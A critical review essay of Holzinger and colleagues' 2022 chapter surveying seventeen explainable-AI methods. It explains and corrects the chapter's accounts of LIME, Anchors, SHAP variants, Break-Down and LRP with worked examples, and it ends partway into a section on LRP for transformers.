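# "Explainable AI Methods - A Brief Overview" by Holzinger, Saranti, Molnar, Biecek and Samek (2022)

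## What is the chapter, and which methods does it cover?

*Explainable AI Methods - A Brief Overview* (2022), by Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues, is a 26-page book chapter that introduces 17 methods for explaining what machine learning models do. A machine learning model is a program that learns its rule for turning inputs into outputs from example data, rather than getting it from a programmer. The authors wrote for beginners, "especially application engineers and data scientists". They also hoped to help practitioners choose a method and to help developers of new methods see where the existing ones fall short. The chapter appeared in April 2022 in *xxAI - Beyond Explainable AI*, an open-access volume published by Springer.

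### Why a model needs explaining

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. An applicant fills in a form with details such as income, existing debts and years in the current job. Each of these input variables is a feature (in a photograph, the features are the pixels). The model returns a 32% risk of default, which is above the bank's limit of 20%, so the bank refuses the loan and the applicant asks why.

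If the model were a short points table, a clerk could read the answer off it. But it may be a deep neural network, which passes the inputs through many layers of simple units and can have millions of weights, all set during training. An engineer can inspect every weight and still not be able to trace how the form led to the refusal. Or the bank may rent the model from another firm, so that it can only send in forms and get numbers back. People in the field call either kind a black-box model.

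Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on methods that show people why a model gives the outputs it gives. IEEE's topic page *Explainable AI* distinguishes explainability from interpretability. Explainability means that one can say why a particular output came about. Interpretability is stronger and means that one can inspect the mechanism directly. The points table is interpretable but the neural network isn't, so any explanation of the network has to be post hoc, meaning that it is made after training for a model that wasn't built to be interpretable. Nearly all the methods in the chapter are post hoc.

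One option is for the bank to give the applicant a list of attributions, which are numbers for each feature's share in the prediction. Suppose the model's average prediction over all applicants is 12%. That average can serve as the baseline, the reference point for the prediction, and the attributions then divide up the 20 points between 12% and 32%. Debts add 11 points, the short time in the job adds 12, and a decent income subtracts 3. Methods based on Lloyd Shapley's game theory calculate such numbers from a value function, which gives the model's expected output when only some of the features are known (only the income, for example).

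The bank could also use a surrogate model, a simple formula that approximates the complex model, usually only for inputs similar to this applicant's. Or, instead of numbers, it could give a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the decision. For example, the applicant would have got the loan with 4,000 euros less debt.

All of these are local explanations, because each concerns a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, for example that debts weigh more than income across all the bank's customers. A method is model-agnostic if it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, including rented ones. Other methods need the model's weights or its gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes as each input changes.

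An explanation can also be wrong. If the bank cites the applicant's debts but the model relied on the postcode, the explanation lacks faithfulness, meaning it does not match what the model computes. The applicant has no way to notice, because debts are a believable reason.

Holzinger and colleagues give two reasons for making AI explainable. Opaque models do not foster trust, and European data protection law, in force since May 2018, makes them harder to use in areas that affect people's lives, such as medicine.

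### Where the name comes from

Holzinger and colleagues wrongly credit DARPA, the US military's research agency, with coining the term "explainable AI". Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso had used it thirteen years before DARPA's programme began, in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004). They described an "Explainable AI (XAI)" feature in Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army company commanders. The game's AI controlled up to 200 soldiers and civilians, and players could not always see how their orders had led to the soldiers' actions. So in the review after each mission, a player could click on a soldier and choose questions from a menu about what the platoon was doing.

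The group kept using the name, for example in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring* by Lane, Core and colleagues. Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, lists the 2004 paper as the earliest use. The idea is older, and van Lent and colleagues point to Mycin, a medical program from the 1970s. They note that developers of such programs added explanations because doctors would not accept a diagnosis without one.

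For the claim, the chapter cites a 2019 article by Gunning and Aha. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* explains why DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" when naming a programme it launched in May 2017, but choosing the name does not mean that DARPA invented it. Gunning had presented the plan to prospective bidders in August 2016, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016).

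Van Lent used the term first and DARPA made it popular, as two reviews of the field report: *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023). The 2021 review came out almost a year before the chapter. The rest of the chapter doesn't depend on this point, but anyone citing the origin of the term should cite the 2004 paper.

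### The workshop, the seminar and the authors

The volume goes back to the *XXAI* workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) on 18 July 2020, where Wojciech Samek gave the *Opening Remarks* (2020). In the workshop's abstract, the organisers said the field had already achieved robust heatmaps, which are coloured overlays that mark the parts of an image a neural network relied on. They now wanted explanations of other kinds of model, such as random forests and systems that learn by trial and error, explanations in other forms, such as dialogue, and ways to use explanations to improve a model.

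In the 397-page *xxAI*, Holzinger, Goebel and colleagues collected revised and extended papers from the workshop. The methods chapter comes directly after the editorial, and a newcomer would need it to follow the rest of the book. It is not really a record of the workshop, since it includes references from February 2022 and, according to its acknowledgements, draws partly on a seminar on XAI that Andreas Holzinger had taught at Graz University of Technology since 2015. (The tutorial slides of Holzinger (2019), *From Interactive ML to Explainable AI*, give 2016 as the seminar's first year.) A predecessor, the volume on XAI that Samek co-edited in 2019, had passed 300,000 downloads, according to Fraunhofer HHI (2022), the Berlin research institute where Samek heads the AI department.

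Holzinger works mainly on AI in medicine and has long argued for keeping a human in the loop, so that a person contributes knowledge or judgement while the system learns or decides. Anna Saranti, from Holzinger's lab, had worked with Holzinger on neural networks for graph data. Christoph Molnar wrote *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a free online textbook that courses such as Paderborn University's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) list as reading. Przemyslaw Biecek created DALEX, a software package for examining models, and co-wrote a textbook on the subject. Samek co-invented Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which traces a neural network's output back to its inputs.

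### The 17 methods

Each entry explains the idea behind the method, links to code on GitHub, and discusses strengths and drawbacks, except that the entry on causal models has no code link. Most entries take about a page. The chapter has no table comparing the methods, so the one below lists what each method needs and what it returns.

A graph is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network takes graphs as input. A causal graph has arrows from causes to effects, for instance from age to income. A knowledge graph holds what experts know about how things relate. Activations are the numbers that a network's units produce for a given input. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

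| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) | The model's outputs for many altered copies of one input | A simple linear surrogate model that holds near that input |
| Anchors | Many calls to the model, and a way of altering inputs | An IF-THEN rule under which the prediction stays the same |
| GraphLIME | A graph neural network, and the features of the nodes around the one in question | The node features on which the prediction depends |
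| LRP (Layer-wise Relevance Propagation) | A neural network's structure, weights and activations | A positive or negative relevance score for each input, such as a pixel |
| DTD (Deep Taylor Decomposition) | The same access, and a reference point for each layer | Relevance scores for the inputs |
| PDA (Prediction Difference Analysis) | The model's class probabilities with and without each feature | A score for each feature, for or against the class |
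| TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) | Activations and gradients, and example images with and without a concept such as "striped" | The share of a class's images in which the concept counted towards the class |
| XGNN (Explainable Graph Neural Networks) | A graph neural network, and rules for what counts as a valid graph | Newly generated graphs that are typical of a class in the model's eyes |
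| SHAP (Shapley values) | A value function over all subsets of features | An attribution for each feature; together they bridge baseline and prediction |
| ASV (Asymmetric Shapley Values) | The same, and a causal graph of the features | Attributions that give more weight to features that cause others |
| Break-Down | A value function, with features added one after another | Attributions for one chosen order, and signs of features that interact |
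| Shapley Flow | A causal graph and a reference observation | An attribution for each edge of the causal graph |
| Textual Explanations of Visual Models | An image classifier, and a text generator trained with it | A sentence naming what sets the predicted class apart |
| Integrated Gradients | A model with gradients, and a baseline input such as a black image | An attribution for each feature |
| Causal Models | A reinforcement learning agent, and a learned causal model of its surroundings | Answers to "why" and "why not" questions about an action |
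| Meaningful Perturbations | The model's reactions to an input with parts masked | The smallest mask that makes the prediction drop most |
| X-NeSyL (Explainable Neural-Symbolic Learning) | An image classifier still in training, and experts' knowledge graph | A classifier whose feature importances follow the experts' view |

### How the authors chose

The abstract's phrase "a few selected methods" describes the 17 better than the introduction's "some of the most popular methods". Holzinger and colleagues report no literature search and no criteria for inclusion. They do chart GitHub stars, the bookmarks that users leave on a code project, for nine code libraries between 2016 and 2022. But they can't have based the selection on this chart, because it covers code for methods they had already picked, plus one general toolbox. Eight of the 17 entries have no counterpart on it, including Integrated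 Gradients, which they describe as widespread. Shapley Flow and X-NeSyL date from 2021, so they had had little time to become popular.

The chapter leaves out plain gradient-based sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each input, and simple occlusion, which covers up parts of the input and tracks the output. A footnote explains that both are older than LIME and LRP and have "various disadvantages", and refers to two reviews that Samek co-wrote. This reason is a bit thin, since the chapter also lists disadvantages for most of the 17 methods it covers. In practice the reader loses little, because Integrated Gradients is a more careful use of gradients, and PDA and Meaningful Perturbations are more careful kinds of occlusion.

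The omission of Grad-CAM is harder to explain. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at a late layer of a network to make a heatmap of the image regions that supported a class. The chapter has no entry for it, and its 91 references don't include the paper that introduced it. Yet *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists it with LIME and LRP among the most prominent methods for deep learning, and Holzinger used it in 2019 as the example of a gradient method. An engineer who works with images will run into it early on.

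Counterfactual explanations have no entry of their own either. They appear in the entry on causal models, where they concern an agent's choice of action, and in the discussion of SHAP, where Holzinger et al. suggest that they might be preferable when someone needs a short explanation. The chapter doesn't explain how to produce them. The course at Paderborn University gives LIME, Anchors, SHAP and counterfactual explanations as its examples of local model-agnostic methods, and the chapter has entries for the first three.

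Lastly, the chapter leaves out models that are interpretable from the start, like the bank's points table or a small decision tree. This is reasonable, since its stated scope is methods "for explaining complex models". X-NeSyL comes closest because it shapes the network during training, but the result is still a neural network. Stockholm University's *Explainable AI* course lists intrinsically interpretable models first among its topics. That is a sensible place to start for the refused loan, because if a points table predicts defaults about as well as the network, the bank can use the table and needs no post hoc explanation.

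Three of the 17 methods come from the authors' groups. Samek co-wrote the papers that introduced LRP and DTD, and Break-Down comes from Biecek's group. (Ruth Fong, who co-devised Meaningful Perturbations, was also one of the volume's editors.) It was reasonable to include all three methods. LRP was widely used, in fields from language processing to meteorology, and DTD provides the mathematical basis for most of LRP's rules. People used Break-Down through DALEX, one of the nine libraries on the star chart.

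The authors' stake shows, if anywhere, in the wording of the discussions. Under Break-Down, Holzinger and colleagues criticize additive methods such as SHAP, citing a paper that Biecek co-wrote, but they mention no drawback of Break-Down itself. They do mention a drawback of LRP, which is that adapting its rules to new kinds of network takes work. They also call LRP "trustworthy and robust", citing a comparison that Samek co-wrote.

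## How do the methods that work on any model explain a prediction?

Even a bank that rents its model can investigate why the model refused an applicant by changing entries in the application and seeing how the model's score changes. Eight of the chapter's 17 methods build on this idea: LIME, Anchors, SHAP, ASV, Break-Down, Shapley Flow, PDA and Meaningful Perturbations. They differ in how they alter the input and how they turn the resulting changes in output into an explanation. Most of the problems with these methods come from the altered inputs.

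### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. To build its surrogate model, LIME first makes many altered copies of the input, by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of a photo, and records the output of the model being explained for each copy. It then weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and the width σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Finally, it fits a linear formula to the outputs, counting closer copies more. The formula can use only a few features, and its coefficients are the explanation.

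LIME's explanation can depend heavily on the neighbourhood. For the model f(x) = x³, the true slope at x = 1 is 3. A line through samples at 0.9 and 1.1 has a slope of 3.01, but a line through samples at 0 and 2 has a slope of 4. If LIME uses all four samples, the slope is 3.01 with a σ of 0.25, 3.66 with a σ of 0.5 and 3.97 with a σ of 1. A very small σ is also risky, because few samples count and the line may fit noise. According to Interpretable Machine Learning's *LIME Pitfalls*, a set of teaching slides from LMU Munich, there is no automatic procedure for choosing the neighbourhood.

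Holzinger and colleagues object that LIME explains the surrogate and not the model, so the explanation is only as good as the fit. In a credit data example from the Munich slides, a random forest gave one customer a probability of 0.143, while a linear surrogate with three features gave 0.283. A surrogate with all nine features, and curves in place of straight lines, gave 0.148 but was harder to read. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* by Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) summarises a proof by Garreau and von Luxburg that original LIME's coefficients are not the model's slopes, because it sorts numerical features into bins. Each coefficient is proportional to a slope, but the factor differs from feature to feature, so even the ranking of the coefficients can mislead.

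The chapter's criticism that explanations require a lot of computation applies to some models more than others. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 samples, but about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image-classification network.

The last objection is that LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. The weights make distant samples count less, which is why Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but the nearby samples are still random. The Munich slides also show that two almost identical inputs can get very different explanations. This happened with a random forest on a circular pattern but not with a logistic regression, where one line fits everywhere. Fixing the random seed makes repeated runs agree, but it doesn't make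 the explanation more accurate.

Still, a rough linear approximation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it correctly classified 94% of the posts held out from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

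### Anchors

A LIME explanation doesn't specify which other cases it applies to. Anchors, a method by the same inventors, addresses this by returning a rule, such as "IF debts exceed 20,000 euros AND time in the job is under a year, THEN refuse." Coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies. Precision is the share of those cases that the model puts in the same class as the case being explained. If the rule covers 40 of 200 applicants and the model predicts refusal for 38 of the 40, coverage is 0.20 and precision is 0.95.

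The algorithm proposes candidate rules, tests them with many calls to the model, keeps the best few and extends them with further conditions. At a precision of 0.95, one in twenty of the cases a rule covers gets a different class, so Holzinger and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that the class stays the same however much the other features change. They also suggest coverage as a measure of fidelity to the model, but precision would be better, because a rule with no conditions has a coverage of 1 even if it is wrong half the time.

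"Explainable AI Methods - A Brief Overview" rightly warns of several practical problems with Anchors. The method needs many calls to the model and has several settings to tune. Near the model's decision boundary, its rules get long and apply to few cases. The rules can also become trivial if one class dominates. For example, if a bank approves 95% of applicants, the rule "approve everyone" already has a precision of 0.95.

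### SHAP

SHAP treats the features as a team and divides the gap between baseline and prediction among them. Holzinger and colleagues define its value function, for any subset S of known features, as

e_S = E[f(x) | x_S = x*_S]

where x* is the case to explain. If S contains only income, e_S is the model's average output over people with this applicant's income. SHAP reveals the features one by one, records how far each moves the value, and averages each feature's moves over all possible orderings.

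Shapley proved that this is the only way of sharing that satisfies four axioms, which Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, spell out:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gap.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same share.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, so are its shares.

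The chapter has three cautions about SHAP, on computation time, sparsity and dependent features. Exact calculation is slow because it uses every subset of the features, and ten features have 1,024 subsets while thirty have over a billion. Aas and colleagues put the limit for exact calculation at about ten features. Kernel SHAP, a common approximation, uses only a sample of the subsets, though Holzinger and colleagues still call it slow. They note that faster versions exist for tree-based and additive models.

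SHAP explanations also aren't sparse. Every feature that shifts the prediction gets a number, however small, so an applicant whose form has fifty fields may get fifty numbers.

The next part covers the caution about dependent features. The chapter doesn't mention another common mistake, which is to read SHAP values as facts about the world. Ragodos and colleagues found 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, and 42% of them drew conclusions about the data and not just about the model. In simulations where the true relationships were straight lines, the explanations typically failed to match the true effects and often even had the wrong sign. This is partly by design in SHAP, whose values reflect how far a feature lies from its average. Someone with unusually low debts therefore gets a negative number for debts, although debts raise the risk. Dividing each value by that distance helps,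 but Ragodos and colleagues still advise using SHAP only to suggest hypotheses.

*A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) reports that SHAP and LIME results for heart-attack data depended heavily on the model and on correlations between features. Two models can reach similar predictions in different ways, so the dependence on the model is not in itself a defect.

### When the model uses a proxy

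With the SHAP formula that Holzinger and colleagues give, a protected attribute, such as age or sex, can get a nonzero value even if it does not directly affect the model's score. They incorrectly write that its value would be zero.

Suppose a model uses only x1, a proxy such as job category, so f = x1. The protected attribute x2 always equals x1, each value (0 or 1) has a probability of 1/2, and the case to explain is (1,1). The baseline is 0.5 and the prediction is 1, so the two features share a difference of 0.5. Under the chapter's conditional formula, knowing x1 = 1 raises the expected output to 1, and so does knowing x2 = 1, because it reveals x1. Whichever feature comes first gets the full 0.5, so averaging over the two orderings gives each feature 0.25, even though the model doesn't use x2.

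The alternative, the marginal version, fixes the known features and draws the others from the data regardless of the known values. Knowing x2 then leaves the expected output at 0.5, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this same example to argue for the marginal version. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, however the features affect each other in the outside world, so to learn what one input does, you set it by hand and leave the rest alone.

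In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten features. The conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. They point out that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it is sensitive to a forbidden feature. This doesn't violate any axiom, because the axioms apply to the value function, not the model. In the example above, x2 adds something to the value function but nothing to f.

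Holzinger and colleagues also warn that SHAP extrapolates when features are dependent, meaning that it queries the model on inputs unlike any in the data. This is true of the marginal version, which would use (1,0) and (0,1) in the example, but the conditional formula avoids such inputs. The paper they cite for this point, *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020), distinguishes the two. It explains that marginal methods extrapolate but give zero to unused features, while conditional methods avoid extrapolating but can give credit to unused features. The chapter defines the conditional version and then describes the behaviour of the marginal one. This mix-up goes back to Lundberg and Lee, who proposed SHAP. They defined it with the conditional formula and used the marginal one as an approximation. Kernel SHAP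 still does this, so someone who runs it will see roughly the behaviour the chapter describes.

The chapter's remark that conditional versions of SHAP exist only for tree-based models was out of date. Aas and colleagues had extended Kernel SHAP to dependent features for any model in 2019, with a software package. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues gave two more general methods in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), which is in the chapter's reference list. Both groups also say that Tree SHAP, the version for trees, isn't properly conditional, because it accounts for only part of the dependence between features. There are now enough methods that *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) advises on when to use each.

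### Which version is right?

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues make the best case for the conditional version. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of people, but the marginal value for sex dropped to zero. A firm could therefore use such a penalty to make a biased model look unbiased. The conditional values were similar for both networks.

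They also tested whether the explanations were correct, using artificial data with 20 features. The outliers were cases in which the first five features broke the usual pattern, so those five should have got the largest values. The marginal version got this wrong for a quarter of the outliers with little noise and two thirds with more. The conditional version did far better because it never ran the model on combinations of feature values that do not occur.

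Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. With data from a loan site, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then set them to their averages one at a time, starting from the top, and tracked the predicted risk. It fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But in a linear model like theirs, a feature's marginal value equals the drop in the score when that feature is set to its average, so this test was almost certain to favour the marginal ranking. Their other test used 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated drug response. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because it also attributed importance to genes that had been left out of the model in favour of a correlated one.

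This seems the right way to settle it. The refused applicant wants to know how the bank's model used the form, and needs the marginal version. A biologist looking for genes wants to learn about the data, so the conditional version is better. An auditor could use the conditional version to look for proxies, as long as nobody takes a value above zero as proof that the model uses the attribute.

Researchers have not agreed on which version should be the default. In 2019 the inventors of ASV called the marginal version standard, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. Anyone who reports SHAP values should say which version they used.

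### Adding causes: ASV

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the symmetry axiom. The method, ASV, averages only over orderings in which known causes come before their effects. If x2 causes x1 in the proxy example, only one ordering is left, so x2 gets 0.5 and x1 gets 0. In census data, sex had a fairly small SHAP value but the largest ASV, because it also predicts marital status, occupation and working hours.

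The chapter recommends ASV for checking fairness, on the grounds that SHAP gives an unused attribute zero while ASV captures its indirect effect. But these claims can't both be true with the same value function. SHAP already gives the unused attribute x2 a value of 0.25 with the conditional formula, and with the marginal formula x2 gets zero in every ordering, so its ASV is zero too.

The inventors' own test for discrimination also uses the opposite order, with features that may legitimately influence the decision first and the protected attribute after them. In simulated university admissions, women mostly applied to the more competitive department. With department placed first, the ASV of gender was about zero. When the researchers added unreported referrals that favoured men, its ASV was clearly nonzero. So if job category is a legitimate ground for a loan decision, it goes first, which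 reverses the result.

| Method | Proxy x1 (used) | Protected attribute x2 (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SHAP, marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| ASV, x2 first as the cause | 0 | 0.5 |
| ASV, x1 first as a legitimate ground | 0.5 | 0 |

The four rows are for the same model but different questions, and the answers in the ASV rows depend partly on a moral or legal judgement that the user has to supply. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a way to use causal knowledge without giving up symmetry, based on what the model would return if someone actively set the known features. This would give x2 a value of 0.25 if x2 causes x1, and zero if x1 causes x2.

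### Interactions: Break-Down and Shapley Flow

Averaging over orderings can also hide how features work together. For example, the model f = x1·x2 has a baseline of 0.25 if the two features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. At (1,1), if x1 comes first, it adds 0.25 and x2 then adds 0.5. If x2 comes first, the amounts swap, so SHAP gives each feature the average, 0.375. The additive model −0.5 + 0.75·x1 + 0.75·x2 has the same baseline, prediction and SHAP values at this point. The SHAP values at (1,1) therefore cannot distinguish the two models, even though at (1,0) the additive model returns 0.25 and the product returns 0.

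Break-Down compares the orderings, reports where a feature's contribution changes, and shows the attributions for one ordering, which it picks with a rule of thumb. Holzinger and colleagues call a change in contribution between orderings a sign of interaction. That holds when the features are independent, as they are here. When features are dependent, the paper's conditional formula can produce a change without any interaction. In the proxy example, the contributions switch from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5) even though f = x1 has no interaction. Showing only one ordering can also mislead, because for the product it makes one of two equal features look twice as important as the other. SHAP interaction values, which Molnar and colleagues list among the remedies, avoid having to pick an ordering.

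Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph instead of to the features. In the proxy example, all the credit would flow from x2 to x1 and then to the output, so a reader could see that the model uses x1 and that x1 depends on x2. However, the graph is readable only when there are few features.

### Hiding parts of the input: PDA and Meaningful Perturbations

PDA (Prediction Difference Analysis) hides one feature at a time and measures how much the probability of a class drops. To hide a feature, one can mark it as unknown, retrain the model without it, or average over its possible values. PDA needs much less computation than SHAP because it doesn't test other subsets of features, but as a result it gives no credit to features that duplicate each other. If we hide x1 in the proxy example and average over the values that fit x2, the prediction stays at 1. Hiding x2 doesn't change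 the prediction either, so both features get zero, although the model uses only x1. Retraining without x1 doesn't help, since the new model can use x2 instead. The chapter does not mention this problem.

Meaningful Perturbations, by Fong and Vedaldi, works mainly on images. It searches for the smallest mask that makes the prediction drop the most, and the mask can hide several regions together. The original algorithm improves the mask step by step using gradients, which a model rented through an API doesn't supply and a random forest doesn't have. Holzinger and colleagues' description of the method as model-agnostic, working directly on any machine learning model, is therefore true of the idea but not of the original algorithm. Searching for the mask by trial and error would avoid the need for gradients but take a great many calls to the model.

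Covering part of a photo also produces an image unlike any the network has seen, so the prediction may drop because of the odd patch rather than what it hides. Holzinger and colleagues raise this problem for Meaningful Perturbations but not for LIME, although the Munich slides list it as LIME's first pitfall. But Molnar and colleagues note that strange inputs are the right ones if you want to know how the model reacts outside its usual data.

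For images, the chapter mentions a remedy, which is to fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model. This amounts to choosing the conditional version again, and it has a similar drawback. If the rest of the photo shows a dog, the generative model may restore the hidden head, and the head will then seem unimportant.

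## How do the methods built for neural networks and learning agents work?

A bank that owns its neural network can change entries on a form and watch the score, but it can also read the network's weights, activations and gradients, or change how the network trains. Most of the chapter's other nine methods need such access. Holzinger and colleagues praise layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) most strongly, though other researchers have disputed its reliability for years.

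### LRP

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts from the score to explain, such as 10 for "cat", and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. At each step, it divides each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that feed into it. The relevances in every layer add up to 10, including the pixel scores at the end. Pixels with positive scores supported "cat", and those with negative scores counted against it.

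A propagation rule determines how a unit divides its relevance. Take a unit with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and −1. The inputs contribute 3 and −2, so the output is 1. Suppose the unit also has a relevance R of 1 to pass on. The basic rule divides it in proportion to the contributions:

R_i = (x_i·w_i / Σ_k x_k·w_k) · R

The basic rule gives the inputs relevances of 3 and −2. Another common rule counts only positive contributions and gives them relevances of 1 and 0. Both pairs add up to 1, but the second input counts heavily against the output under the basic rule and is irrelevant under the other. Rules that conserve the same total can therefore give different explanations.

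The basic rule is also unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions were 3 and −2.99, the output would be 0.01, and a relevance of 1 would be split into 300 and −299. The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small number to the denominator, but the total relevance is then only roughly conserved.

Many image networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative. In such networks, LRP's basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie*. So the simplest form of LRP is closely related to the gradient methods that the chapter leaves out.

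### Deep Taylor Decomposition

DTD (Deep Taylor Decomposition) offers a mathematical reason for choosing one rule over another. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point, using the function's value and gradient at that point. DTD picks a reference point x̃, the root point, where the unit's relevance is zero. The whole relevance then comes from the difference between the input and the root point:

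R(x) = Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂R/∂x_i, with the gradient taken at x̃

Each term of the sum is the relevance of one input. The unit above outputs 3x1 − x2 when that is positive, so any point on the line x2 = 3x1 can serve as the root point. Using the formulas in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* by Sixt and Landgraf (2022), three common rules work out as follows:

| Rule | Root point | Relevance of the two inputs |
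|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | 3 and −2 |
| Positive contributions only | (2/3, 2) | 1 and 0 |
| Nearest root point | (0.7, 2.1) | 0.9 and 0.1 |

The theory allows all three, so the user can't determine from it which one is right. Sixt and Landgraf prove a more general version of this for whole networks. If the root points don't change when a layer's input changes slightly, DTD amounts to multiplying gradients by differences from the root point. If they change with the input, a suitable choice of root points can produce any explanation. Shapley values, by contrast, follow uniquely from their axioms once the value function is fixed.

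A second problem is that, for a ReLU network, the expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning a region where the gradient is constant. Sixt and Landgraf tested four rules on a small, untrained three-layer network, and every rule put some root points outside that region. One network is enough to show that the rules don't guarantee a root point in the right region. Holzinger and colleagues write that LRP's rules have a clear theoretical foundation, unlike methods based purely on heuristics. That goes too far, since choosing the root point is a matter of judgement.

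### Is LRP "trustworthy and robust"?

The chapter's source for this claim is CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark that Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They trained a network to answer questions about computer-generated pictures of three to ten simple objects. To answer "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the network needs information from the part of the picture that shows the sphere, so a good heatmap should put most of its relevance there. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions like this one and 100,000 that are more complex.

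On the simple questions, LRP put 85% of the relevance on the right object on average, compared with 71% for Integrated Gradients, 49% for plain gradients and 9% for Grad-CAM. LRP also scored highest on the complex questions when the target was the specific objects the question singled out.

However, Arras and colleagues state that they tried several versions of each method and reported the one that did best on the benchmark itself. A bank couldn't choose a version this way because it has no answer key. The best-performing LRP used the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, while LRP with the ε-rule throughout did very poorly. The result therefore supports one version of LRP, which fails a different kind of test.

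In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. This changes what the network computes, so a faithful heatmap should change too, but the heatmaps from some methods hardly did. Sixt and colleagues found the same problem with DTD and positive-only LRP. For one photo, the LRP heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical.

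Explanations for different classes become nearly the same because the positive-only rule averages relevance at every layer. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. If the "cat" explanation starts with all its relevance on the left, the split is 60/40 after one layer, 52/48 after two and 50.4/49.6 after three. The "dog" explanation starts with all its relevance on the right and ends at 49.6/50.4. Negative relevance can prevent this, and the basic rule doesn't have the problem. Using the basic rule in the last layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the earlier ones helped only partly. In one network, the choice of class made regions brighter or darker without changing the details, and in a deeper one the problem remained.

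Arras and colleagues replied that their network had 12 layers and its heatmaps still highlighted the right objects. They suggested that the effect might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf then rebuilt the experiment and used LRP to explain a wrong answer instead of the right one. The heatmap did not visibly change, although it did when they changed the question. The network combines the question with the image features partway through, so the question affects which regions the heatmap highlights. The heatmap can thus show which parts of the image the network used, but not why it answered "metal" rather than "rubber".

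Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), among them Samek, criticised the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They point out that a heatmap of pure noise gets an excellent score because it changes completely every time. Randomising only the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so a region that those layers ignore should stay irrelevant. Some networks also have connections that bypass the randomised layer, so their output may barely change. The researchers instead blurred the patches that each heatmap ranked highest, and the network's score fell more with LRP's heatmaps than with those from gradient methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed on specially designed tasks.

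These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. But Binder and colleagues accept randomisation as a pass-or-fail test, and their objections don't apply to the wrong-answer experiment, which left the weights unchanged. The chapter's praise is too broad, because positive-only LRP is useful for finding the part of an image that a network used but doesn't reliably explain the choice between two classes. A user can quickly check this by making a heatmap for the runner-up class and comparing it with the one for the predicted class.

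### LRP for transformers

LRP's rules have to be adapted to new kinds of network, most clearly to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Transformers have attention layers, which calculate from the input how strongly the words should influence one another. The rules above assume fixed weights, so they don't directly cover attention layers.

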